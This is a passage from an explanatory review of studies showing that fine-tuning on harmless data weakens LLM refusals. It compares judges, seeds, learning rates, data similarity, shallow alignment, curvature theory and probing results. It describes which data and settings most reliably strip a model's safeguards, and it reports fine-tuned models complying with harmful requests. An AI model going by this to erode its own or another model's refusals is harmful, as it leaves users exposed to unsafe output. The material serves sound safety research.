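Judges also disagree about coherent answers, because some check whether the model refused and others check whether the answer is harmful. An assistant that responds to a dangerous question with general information and a warning counts as complying, but its answer may be harmless. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both kinds of judge to their Alpaca-trained models, which write full sentences, and found that the rate of compliance was generally higher than the rate of harm. For the smallest Llama, compliance rose overall between the first and fifth epochs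 while harm fell, so researchers could report that the model was getting worse or recovering, depending on which judge they used.

The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion. After training on arithmetic, the larger Llama gave harmful answers much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often than before on a set of 500 requests with plainly harmful intent.

### How much luck is involved

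Two runs with the same data and settings produce different models if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines details such as the order of the examples. Researchers who train only once can't tell how much their result depends on the seed. For this reason, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the seed, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on Alpaca and Dolly, and saved each model after every epoch.

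In every combination, fine-tuning increased the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the models fulfilled, but the size of the increase varied. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73 percent with one seed and 82 percent with another. The models' answers also varied between attempts because the team sampled tokens with some randomness, as most real services do. When asked twice to write something cruel about Asian students, the same model scolded the user once and wrote a xenophobic tirade the other time.

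More training didn't help in these tests, where the rate either kept rising or stayed high through all five epochs. These results may not conflict with those of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, because Fraser and colleagues used a judge that measures compliance, and compliance also rose overall in the later study's smallest Llama. Fraser and colleagues also used a learning rate only a tenth as high, so five epochs may not have changed their models as much.

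Fraser and colleagues describe both models they trained as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to the base versions, so it is unclear which they used. If they started from the base versions, some of the increase came from the models learning to answer requests at all, and the result is weaker evidence that assistants lose their refusals.

The same doubt applies to one of their experiments, which kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by the Llama model being trained. Training on its own answers raised the rate much less than training on the original ones, and with Dolly the model was safer after one epoch. If the model was an assistant, this would suggest that the loss comes from learning unfamiliar answers, since the training procedure was the same. If it was a base model, the result might only mean that it learned little about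 answering from its own text.

Fulfilling a request is also not always dangerous. When one prompt asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, the fine-tuned Llama replied with a gloomy remark about the economy, while Mistral listed real insults. The judge counted both replies as fulfilling the request, so they add the same amount to the rate.

The team ran a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2025. After training on Alpaca or Dolly, the model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before. The team saw in the service's log that OpenAI now runs a safety evaluation during fine-tuning, and the company may take other steps that customers can't see. Qi and colleagues' result for GPT-3.5 Turbo may therefore no longer apply to someone who uses that service. Open models get such protection only if the person training them adds it, so the GPT-4o-mini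 result shouldn't be extended to them.

### Which losses hold up

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken an assistant's refusals. This finding is robust, because it appears with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, in several families of models, and under judges that measure either harm or refusal. Assistants also lost safety after training on conversations, consultations and support messages written in ordinary sentences, so the finding doesn't depend on the judge's trouble with one-letter answers. Good results on the new task are not evidence that refusals have survived.

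The loss has no typical size. Qi and colleagues found increases of 11 to 26 points in two assistants from 2023 after one epoch, and later models have done both better and worse. The original assistant seems to matter a great deal, though one that starts out less safe can either improve, as Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model did, or get worse, as Mistral did. High learning rates are probably harmful, since two of the three teams that varied them found a clear effect and the third left out some of the models that high rates had broken. The effect of more epochs is unsettled. A rise or fall of a few points in a single run means very little.

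For the kitchen firm, the booking-support result is the most worrying, because the data are so similar to its own and the loss was so large. The results for the 8-billion-parameter models suggest that such a loss is avoidable. The firm can't tell from its 2,000 pairs which outcome it will get, so it would have to test the assistant before and after training, and repeat the training with a few different seeds. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because help-desk replies are often short, and a model that answers every question in six words could confuse a judge much as one that answers with a single letter could.

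## Why harmless training data can displace refusals

None of the kitchen firm's 2,000 pairs trains the model to give a bad answer to a harmful request, yet training on similar data has weakened refusals in many assistants. A model uses the same weights for every request, so an update that makes an answer about saucepans more likely also changes, at least slightly, how it responds to requests for help with fraud. Sharing weights doesn't explain much of the weakening by itself, because the change could be tiny and could make refusals either more or less likely.

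Researchers have proposed four explanations for why the change is often large and in the wrong direction. They concern the training data, the opening words of a reply, the size of the pretraining data, and the way a model's behaviour depends on its weights. More than one could be true.

### Data that resemble what the assistant refuses

If two requests produce similar activations in a model, training on one will usually change the answer to the other. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals. Some harmless requests might produce activations close to those of harmful ones but be paired with helpful answers, so training on them could teach the model to help where it used to refuse. If so, these examples should do far more damage than other harmless ones.

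In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson found that fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat on certain small sets of harmless examples substantially weakened its refusals. They attributed the effect to the examples having gradients similar to those of harmful examples. A gradient gives the direction in which training moves the weights, so these examples pushed the model roughly where harmful ones would have.

The effect carries over to other models, but not to every way of training them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, trained two newer assistants on 100 of the damaging examples and, separately, on 100 random examples from the same dataset, Alpaca. A judge model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After full fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 3.70 with the damaging examples and 1.76 with the random ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, the averages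 were 3.68 and 2.92. With LoRA, however, Llama was slightly safer after training on the damaging examples (1.18) than on the random ones (1.31).

The data that first taught the model to refuse may matter too. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) controlled this data by training their own assistants from base models, using about 52,000 ordinary conversations plus a set of refusals. For each assistant, they chose refusals that were similar to the data planned for later fine-tuning, as represented inside the model, dissimilar to it, or random. They then fine-tuned each assistant on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of short chats with summaries.

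The table shows unsafe-answer rates after fine-tuning for the assistants trained on 5,000 refusals.

| Model | Later data | Similar refusals | Random refusals | Dissimilar refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Alpaca | 76.0% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
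| Gemma-2-2B | SAMSum | 81.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Alpaca | 65.7% | 66.3% | 62.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAMSum | 64.7% | 63.7% | 58.3% |

Dissimilar refusals held up better than similar ones in every row and in the eight matching comparisons with only 1,000 refusals. The same result in all sixteen comparisons is unlikely to be luck. Random refusals should fall between the two, and they always did with SAMSum, but they did worse than the similar ones in five of the eight Alpaca comparisons.

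Some of the gap also existed before the later fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter Llama's unsafe-answer rate started at 16.7 percent with similar refusals and 10.3 percent with dissimilar ones. Llama-2-7B gives the cleanest comparison because its versions started within half a percentage point of each other. With 5,000 refusals, they differed by only 3 to 5 points after fine-tuning. The number of refusals mattered more. With random refusals and Alpaca, increasing the number from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered Llama-2-7B's unsafe-answer rate from 56.3 to 41.3 percent.

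Similarity therefore seems to have a real but modest effect. Researchers also have not agreed on which property of harmless data matters most. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists two other candidates from earlier work: outliers within a dataset, and data written as general instructions rather than as a specific task.

### Alignment in the first few tokens

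When Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful requests from Qi's earlier study, 96.1 percent of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to produce such openings, and they call the result shallow alignment. If they are right, later training only has to change the first few tokens of a reply to undo that alignment.

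For this to work, the opening of a reply must largely determine the rest. Qi and colleagues tested this on base models, which had no safety training, by supplying the first words of each reply. With no words supplied, the base version of Llama-2-7B had an unsafe-answer rate of 68.6 percent. When its replies began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Pretraining text rarely follows such an apology with the help requested, so the base models could already complete a refusal once it had begun. Similarly, the assistants often completed an unsafe answer once one had begun.

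The next claim is that post-training changed little after the opening. To check it, Qi and colleagues compared each assistant with its base model one token at a time. They took a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$ from another model, and gave both models the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer. Each model then assigned a probability to every possible next token $w$, and the team calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two sets of probabilities:

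$$D_k = \sum_{w} p_{\text{assistant}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{p_{\text{assistant}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the assistant gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. If there are only two possible tokens, and the assistant gives "I" a probability of 0.99 while the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.2. If both models give it 0.10, the divergence is zero, however harmful the text so far is.

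For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the assistant predicted the next token much as its base model did. Lin and colleagues had found that assistants and base models also differed most at the start of ordinary replies.

Little in ordinary safety training changes how a model behaves past the opening of a reply. People who write demonstrations don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only the model's own replies, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, the model gets almost no training on what to do after a bad opening. This pattern isn't inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before deciding how to answer, and the divergence then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision.

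Assistants often begin helpful replies with a pleasantry such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in a company's data usually start without one. The kitchen firm's reply about the dishwasher, for example, begins with "Yes". If the assistant gives that word a low probability, training on it changes the weights a lot. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large early updates also disrupt the openings of refusals.

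They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SAMSum and on a dataset of database queries, and found that the gradients were indeed much larger for the first few tokens. Around nine-tenths of the rise in unsafe answers came in the first ten steps. The unsafe-answer rate started at 1.5 percent. On SAMSum, it reached 22.1 percent after ten steps and 25.5 percent after more than 600. On database queries, it reached 13.6 percent after ten steps and 14.9 percent by the end.

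This timing fits the explanation but doesn't show that the first tokens are special, because the start of training is unstable for all tokens. A further experiment was meant to separate the effect of the first tokens from that of early instability. It penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and barely constrained later ones. It also used warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows unsafe-answer rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose rate before fine-tuning was again 1.5 percent.

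| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Warm-up only | First-token penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School arithmetic | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

With these harmless datasets, warm-up alone protected the model almost as well as warm-up plus the penalty. On SAMSum, the penalty alone gave no protection. Qi and colleagues credit most of the protection to the penalty. That is fair for the deliberately harmful data they also tested, but their results on harmless data suggest that large early steps are the main problem.

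A different test supports the explanation better. The team trained the assistant to return to a refusal even after the start of a harmful answer, which raised the divergence at later tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, this model gave unsafe answers 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 23.4 percent for the original. After fine-tuning on database queries, the rates were 3.8 and 15.4 percent. The modified model had also received extra training on refusals, so the change at later tokens may not explain the whole difference.

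Shallow alignment can't be the whole cause either, because Gemma had it too. Gemma began 96.7 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I am unable", and its divergence was also concentrated at the start. Yet fine-tuning on the three harmless datasets raised its unsafe-answer rate from 1.8 percent to at most 2.9 percent. The team used a learning rate only a quarter as high for Gemma, which may be why. A shallow refusal seems easy to displace, but fine-tuning still has to change the model enough to do it.

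### Drift back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that further training lets a model move back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity, comparing the model to a stretched spring. Because the pretraining dataset is much larger than the alignment dataset, training on new data should damage alignment first.

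Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so better prediction and better compression are the same thing. A model of limited size has to share its capacity among several datasets, and it does best overall by favouring the largest. Ji and colleagues prove a result about what happens when a small third dataset joins the pretraining and alignment data:

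$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right)$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{align}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{pre}}$ measure how poorly the model compresses each dataset, $l$ is the size of the new data relative to the alignment data, and $k$ is the size of the pretraining data relative to the alignment data. $\Theta$ means that the two sides match up to a constant factor. Predictions on the alignment data therefore get worse about $k$ times as fast as predictions on the pretraining data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, $k$ would be about 2,900, even if all of its post-training data counted as alignment data.

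However, the theorem is about a model trained on all three datasets together, and fine-tuning doesn't usually work that way. The kitchen firm would train only on its own 2,000 pairs, so its loss function wouldn't reward the model for predicting pretraining text well. The proof also assumes that probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which Ji and colleagues call the main limitation of their theory.

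Their experiments are closer to real fine-tuning. In one, they saved three checkpoints while training base models on demonstrations, then trained each checkpoint on replies written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's replies gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though a few of the differences were tiny. For Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, for example, the loss was 0.159 when the second checkpoint was trained on the first's replies and 0.202 when the first was trained on the second's. This is consistent with a pull towards pretraining, but the later checkpoint had already passed through the earlier one during training, so its loss may have been lower simply because it used to write such replies itself.

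In another experiment, they trained base models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe behaviour, then on fewer examples of unsafe behaviour. Models with more safe training lost the safe behaviour faster at first, then the decline levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The pattern was similar when they reversed the order with positive and negative film reviews, so the effect isn't specific to safety.

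The second stage of each of these experiments used data showing the opposite behaviour, not harmless data. Training on such data pushes a model away from its alignment whether or not the model also tends to drift back. The results show that a little opposing data can undo a lot of alignment, but not that a model will revert when the new data have nothing to do with safety.

The measured safety losses are also hard to explain as reversion to the base model. If fine-tuning caused reversion, longer training should make a model less safe, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often recovered in later epochs, and some assistants became safer than they were at the start. Fine-tuned assistants also still answer requests, whereas a fully reverted model would continue them as text. This is weaker evidence against reversion, because the demonstrations reward answering but include no refusals.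 Reversion may therefore describe how a model ends up once training stops reinforcing a behaviour, without explaining what disrupted that behaviour.

### Where refusals are sensitive to the weights

Some small changes to a model's weights barely affect refusals, while others of the same size destroy them. Springer and colleagues try to explain why training on an unrelated task would produce the destructive kind.

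They measure alignment by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal replies. Let $\theta^*$ be the assistant's weights before fine-tuning and $\Delta\theta$ the weight update. They assume that the assistant starts out perfectly aligned, so a tiny change in any direction has no first-order effect, just as the ground is level at the very top of a hill. The loss of alignment $\Delta u$ then depends on how sharply the hill curves:

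$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the model's probabilities for those replies change as the weights move in each direction. Along one of its principal directions, with curvature $\lambda$, a step of length $s$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda s^2$. A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by 0.5 when the curvature is 100, and by 0.00005, or 10,000 times less, when the curvature is 0.01.

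The sensitive subspace is the span of the $d$ leading eigenvectors of $F$, which are the directions with the highest curvature, and $d$ is far smaller than the number of weights $n$. Springer and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues, who found that changing a particular 3 percent of the weights caused safety to collapse, while changing a random 3 percent had almost no effect.

A random update should nearly always lie almost entirely outside such a small subspace, with only a fraction $d/n$ of its squared length inside on average. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and the loss on refusals has a curvature of 100 in 1,000 directions and none in the others. A random step of length 0.1 would then raise that loss by about 0.00000007 on average. If fine-tuning on kitchen questions moved the weights at random with respect to refusals, the firm would not need to worry about losing them.

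### How training bends towards the sensitive directions

Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, and its direction changes as it goes. Imagine a model with just two weights, measured from their starting values. The weight $x$ helps with the new task, and refusals depend on the weight $y$. Let the fine-tuning loss be

$$L(x, y) = -x - c\,xy$$

where $c$ is a positive number. At the start $x = 0$, so changing $y$ does nothing for the task and training increases only $x$. But once $x$ is above zero, increasing $y$ lowers the loss as well, and training begins to move $y$ at a rate of $cx$. Early in training, after time $t$, $x$ has grown to about $t$ and $y$ to about $ct^2/2$. The first step avoided the sensitive weight completely, and the path still curved into it.

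If refusals have a curvature of $\lambda$ along $y$, the loss of alignment is

$$\Delta u = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}ct^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda c^2 t^4$$

The movement of $y$ grows with the square of time, and the loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement, so the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of time. Doubling the training time moves $y$ four times as far and multiplies the loss of alignment by 16. Time here is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate over the same number of steps has about the same effect.

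The general argument follows the same route. Springer and colleagues describe training as gradient flow, a smooth path that always goes straight downhill on the fine-tuning loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of that loss at the start and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial direction, the second is the bend in the path, and $O(t^3)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $t^3$ when $t$ is small. The theory applies when most of the curvature in refusals lies in a small, sensitive subspace, the initial direction avoids that subspace almost entirely, and the bend has a component inside it. Together, these three requirements form the Alignment Instability Condition. If $P$ picks out the part of a movement inside the sensitive subspace, the strength of the bend is $\gamma = \lVert F^{1/2}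 P H g \rVert$, and the leading part of the alignment loss is at least $\gamma^2 t^4/8$.

If the initial direction of training already overlaps with the sensitive subspace, the path does not need to bend to enter it. Movement into the subspace then grows in proportion to training time, and the damage grows with the square of that time, so doubling the training time quadruples the damage. This case probably includes harmless examples that push the weights the way harmful ones do. The fourth-power law applies to data that look safe at the first step.

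### How far the fourth-power law holds

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their condition. This conclusion depends on several assumptions, and real assistants don't meet all of them.

The theory assumes that the assistant starts out perfectly aligned, so fine-tuning can only make it worse. But the Mistral assistant that Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned started far from perfect, and it often improved with LoRA. From such a starting point, a small change can make alignment better or worse. A weaker assumption, given in an appendix, still requires the assistant to start at a local peak, where any small change makes alignment worse, so the theory can't account for models that became safer.

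Gradient flow is also an idealisation. Real training takes separate steps, each based on a small batch of examples, and common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's gradient. The first step may therefore point into the sensitive subspace even if the gradient does not.

The law applies only to early training, because the formula for the path ignores terms that become important later. The damage couldn't long keep growing 16-fold with every doubling of training time, and in Qi and colleagues' experiments it nearly stopped growing after ten steps.

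The proof also has a gap when training has barely begun. Its formula for alignment loss is an approximation whose error can be as large as a constant times $t^3$, while the damage the theorem is supposed to guarantee grows as $t^4$. At $t = 0.01$, $t^3$ is 100 times as large as $t^4$. For very short training times, the possible error therefore exceeds the guaranteed damage. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its alignment loss is exactly quadratic and moving $x$ doesn't increase it. A real model would need a similar extra condition. The argument makes the bend plausible, but as printed it doesn't prove that every assistant meeting the theorem's condition follows the fourth-power law.

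The experiments test other parts of the theory, including whether the curvature is concentrated. The team estimated $F$ for separate parts of the model from 100 safe replies and found a few large values followed by a steep fall. If each reply contributed one gradient, some concentration was guaranteed, because 100 gradients can span at most 100 directions.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated how much each weight update overlapped with the high-curvature directions. The datasets included harmless data, bad medical and financial advice, and openly harmful answers. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was generally larger for the datasets that did more damage, but the overlap for the 100 damaging Alpaca examples didn't stand out from that of the harmless datasets. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA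 introduces new dominant directions in the weights, which would make the original $F$ a poor guide.

They also state that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but their results include two exceptions. Llama scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either SAMSum or 100 arithmetic problems. None of these experiments tracked the loss of alignment over training time, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

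*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a competing geometric account, in which harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to refusals. This account is meant to explain both why alignment is fragile and why it can often be recovered, whereas the curvature theory covers only the fragility.

### What each explanation predicts for a base model

A base model has few refusals to lose, but the firm might want to keep its other abilities, such as translation and arithmetic. The four explanations differ on whether fine-tuning puts those abilities at risk.

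Shallow alignment is a problem for assistants because it concerns the reply openings they learned in safety training. The ability to add or translate doesn't depend on the first few words of a reply. Shallow alignment might still help explain how a base model loses the refusals it does have, since Wang and colleagues found that these depend heavily on how the reply begins.

If reversion is correct, a base model's abilities should be harder to remove than anything it learns later, because they come from by far the largest dataset. By the same reasoning, if the firm taught a base model to converse and refuse, those habits would come from only a few thousand examples, and the next round of fine-tuning could remove them as easily as it removes an assistant's alignment.

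Hsiung and colleagues tested how data similarity affects refusals, so their work applies to assistants. But training on one kind of input could disturb a model's answers to any similar input. For instance, a base model trained to translate into Chinese might get worse at translating into French, while its arithmetic stayed the same.

The curvature theory makes the widest prediction because its mathematics works for any skill with a set of ideal replies. Springer and colleagues tested only safety, but they mention medical and factual accuracy as other examples. If a base model's arithmetic depends on a few sharply curved directions, and training on kitchen questions bends towards them, the model could lose arithmetic just as an assistant loses refusals. The firm would then avoid losing refusals by choosing the base model, but it could still lose other abilities and would need to test every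 one it wants to keep.

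## Whether the lost alignment is erased or overridden

Researchers often say that fine-tuning overwrites an assistant's alignment, which can mean that it erases the alignment or overrides it. Fine-tuning erases alignment if the model no longer represents harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud, differently from harmless ones. It overrides alignment if the model still represents the difference but no longer acts on it. Both can produce the same rate of unsafe answers.

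A model can lose its ability to recognize harmful requests or its tendency to refuse them without losing the other, because the two are partly separate. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) identifies a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction in a model's activations. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the request.

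Researchers can check for erasure directly by testing whether harmful and harmless requests still produce distinguishable activations after fine-tuning. They can also try to restore refusals with only ten training examples, too few to teach a model what counts as harmful. A third method is to copy activations from the original assistant into the fine-tuned model and see at which layer its refusals return.

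### A collapse after 100 examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, by Guo, Chen and colleagues, combines these approaches. They started from two released assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and made two versions of each that were more cautious, one trained on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000 harmful requests with refusals. Then they fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly for five passes. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to Qi and colleagues' harmful requests.

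| Assistant | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples added | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals added | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples added | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals added | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

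A Llama version aligned by preference training went from 0 to 67.0 percent after fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples. These losses are far larger than most that other teams have measured, and the training settings probably contributed. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the released Llama at 2.4 percent, slightly safer than before.

Other abilities declined less. Guo and colleagues trained separate copies of the assistants on science questions, then on the 100 Alpaca examples. The second round of training lowered accuracy on the science questions from 90.9 to 77.4 percent for Llama and from 96.1 to 91.4 percent for Qwen. But the released version of Llama fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent on MMLU, a broad exam where guessing scores 25 percent, so it lost nearly a third of its margin over guessing.

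The team also tested whether the collapse depends on examples whose gradients conflict with safety. They say that random, high-conflict and low-conflict sets of 100 examples did comparable harm, but they give no rates for the high-conflict sets, and the other figures are more mixed. Under one ranking of the examples, low-conflict data left 53 to 55 percent of answers unsafe across the three Llama versions, compared with 63 to 83 percent for random data. Under another ranking, low-conflict data did less harm than random data in two versions and more in the third. Choosing the data can evidently reduce the damage, but even with the least harmful sets, more than half of the answers were unsafe.

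### Refusal and compliance at each layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally only the final hidden state goes through the output matrix. Guo and colleagues applied that matrix after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, just before the model wrote the first token of its reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* had already used the probabilities of a few opening tokens, such as "I", as a quick substitute for reading whole refusals.

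For a harmful request $x$ and layer $\ell$, they calculated the margin

$$m_\ell(x) = \max_{t \in R} z_\ell(x)_t - \max_{t \in C} z_\ell(x)_t$$

where $z_\ell(x)_t$ is the score of token $t$, $R$ is a set of tokens that open refusals, and $C$ is a set that open compliant answers. A positive margin means that refusal is ahead.

In the assistant with 10,000 added refusals, the refusal score grew through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so on average the refusal score never exceeded it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal survives but compliance outweighs it.

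That reading needs a comparison they don't provide. Scores for many common words may rise towards the output, so a rising score for "I" on harmful requests doesn't by itself show that the model still favours refusal because the request is harmful. Plotting the same scores for harmless requests, or for unrelated words, would show how much of the rise is specific to refusal.

### Swapping activations between the two models

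The logit lens only observes, so the team also intervened. They gave both models the same harmful request, copied the hidden state after one layer from one model into the other, and let the receiving model finish its computation. This is called activation patching. When the aligned model supplies the state, the effect of patching layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{\bar m^{(\ell)} - \bar m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{\bar m_{\text{aligned}} - \bar m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

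where each $\bar m$ is an average margin at the output and $\bar m^{(\ell)}$ is the margin after the patch. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it restored the aligned model's full preference for refusal.

Patching deeper layers had a larger effect, and patching the final layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 percent of the margin. Patching in the other direction made the aligned model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

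The 96.9 percent figure is weak evidence about which layer caused the difference. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the final layer, so copying the final state carries over nearly the whole answer in any case. The weaker effect of patches at earlier layers is more informative. A state copied from the aligned model at these layers does not fully restore refusal after the fine-tuned layers above process it, which suggests that some of the damage is in those later layers. But they can also draw on unpatched activations from earlier tokens, so the result doesn't single out the last layer.

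### Why the curvature result is awkward

The team's third kind of evidence for damage in the late layers is curvature, which measures how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. They estimated it from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and, for comparison, from 100 science questions paired with correct answers. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the curvature for refusals in one of the final layer's matrices was 11.2 times as high as before, while the curvature for science answers was about 1.2 times as high. In the middle layers, the curvature for refusals fell.

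Before fine-tuning, the extra safety training had made refusals much less sensitive to changes in the weights, lowering the highest curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. By Springer and colleagues' formula, the same change in the weights should have done a hundredth of the damage. But the specially aligned versions collapsed about as badly as the released ones. Sharp curvature before fine-tuning therefore can't explain their fragility, and the sharp curvature near the output appeared only in the model that had already lost its refusals.

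Much of this pattern may come from how the team estimated curvature. The estimate squares the gradient of a refusal's log-probability. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's score is $1-p$. Its square is 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.01, a hundred times as large, when $p$ is 0.9. Training on refusals pushes $p$ towards one, which lowers the estimate, especially since the 100 harmful requests came from the same dataset as the extra safety training. Fine-tuning that makes refusals less likely raises the estimate again, whereas the science answers mostly stayed correct.

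The 11.2-fold rise may therefore partly be another measure of the loss of refusals instead of an explanation for it. But this doesn't explain where the rise occurred, since one might expect a general fall in the probability of refusals to raise curvature in the middle layers too.

### The same test on released assistants

Most of these internal measurements come from an assistant to which the team had added thousands of uniform refusals. A developer's own post-training is longer and more varied, and might store refusals differently. Cao, Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* by using eight released assistants with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these on five harmless datasets to make 138 versions, mostly with LoRA and 1,600 examples each. Harmful compliance rose by at least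 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions. General instructions and coding data caused nearly all of the increase. Arithmetic data weakened refusals only in OLMo-2-13B, and medical questions didn't weaken them in any assistant.

In each original assistant, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests by their activations. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two groups were:

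$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a group's average score and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation within the groups. A retention of 1 means the probe separates the groups as well as it did before fine-tuning.

Retention at the last token of the user's request was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins, median retention was 0.87 in models that had kept their refusals and 0.38 in those that had not.

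One example is a request for tools that collect email addresses. On a scale where the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1, Llama's activations at the end of this request scored 0.84 before training on Alpaca and 0.90 after. At the end of the template, however, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and after training the model supplied a list of tools.

This is good evidence against complete erasure, and it comes from ordinary assistants. The loss also involves more than a fault in the final layer. The models that lost refusals began to diverge from the others between 30 and 69 percent of the way through the layers, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise found the strongest degradation in mid-to-late layers. When Cao and colleagues trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, median retention at the end of the template was 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the old probes.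 Some of the information had only been rearranged, but the new probes couldn't recover all of it.

The near-perfect results at the end of the request also depend partly on the test data. In the models with weakened refusals, median retention at that position fell to 0.84 on requests from sources the probes had not been trained on.

A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. The order of events does hint at a causal link, though. After 25 of the 200 training steps, retention at the end of the template had already fallen to 0.50 in the runs that later lost refusals, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

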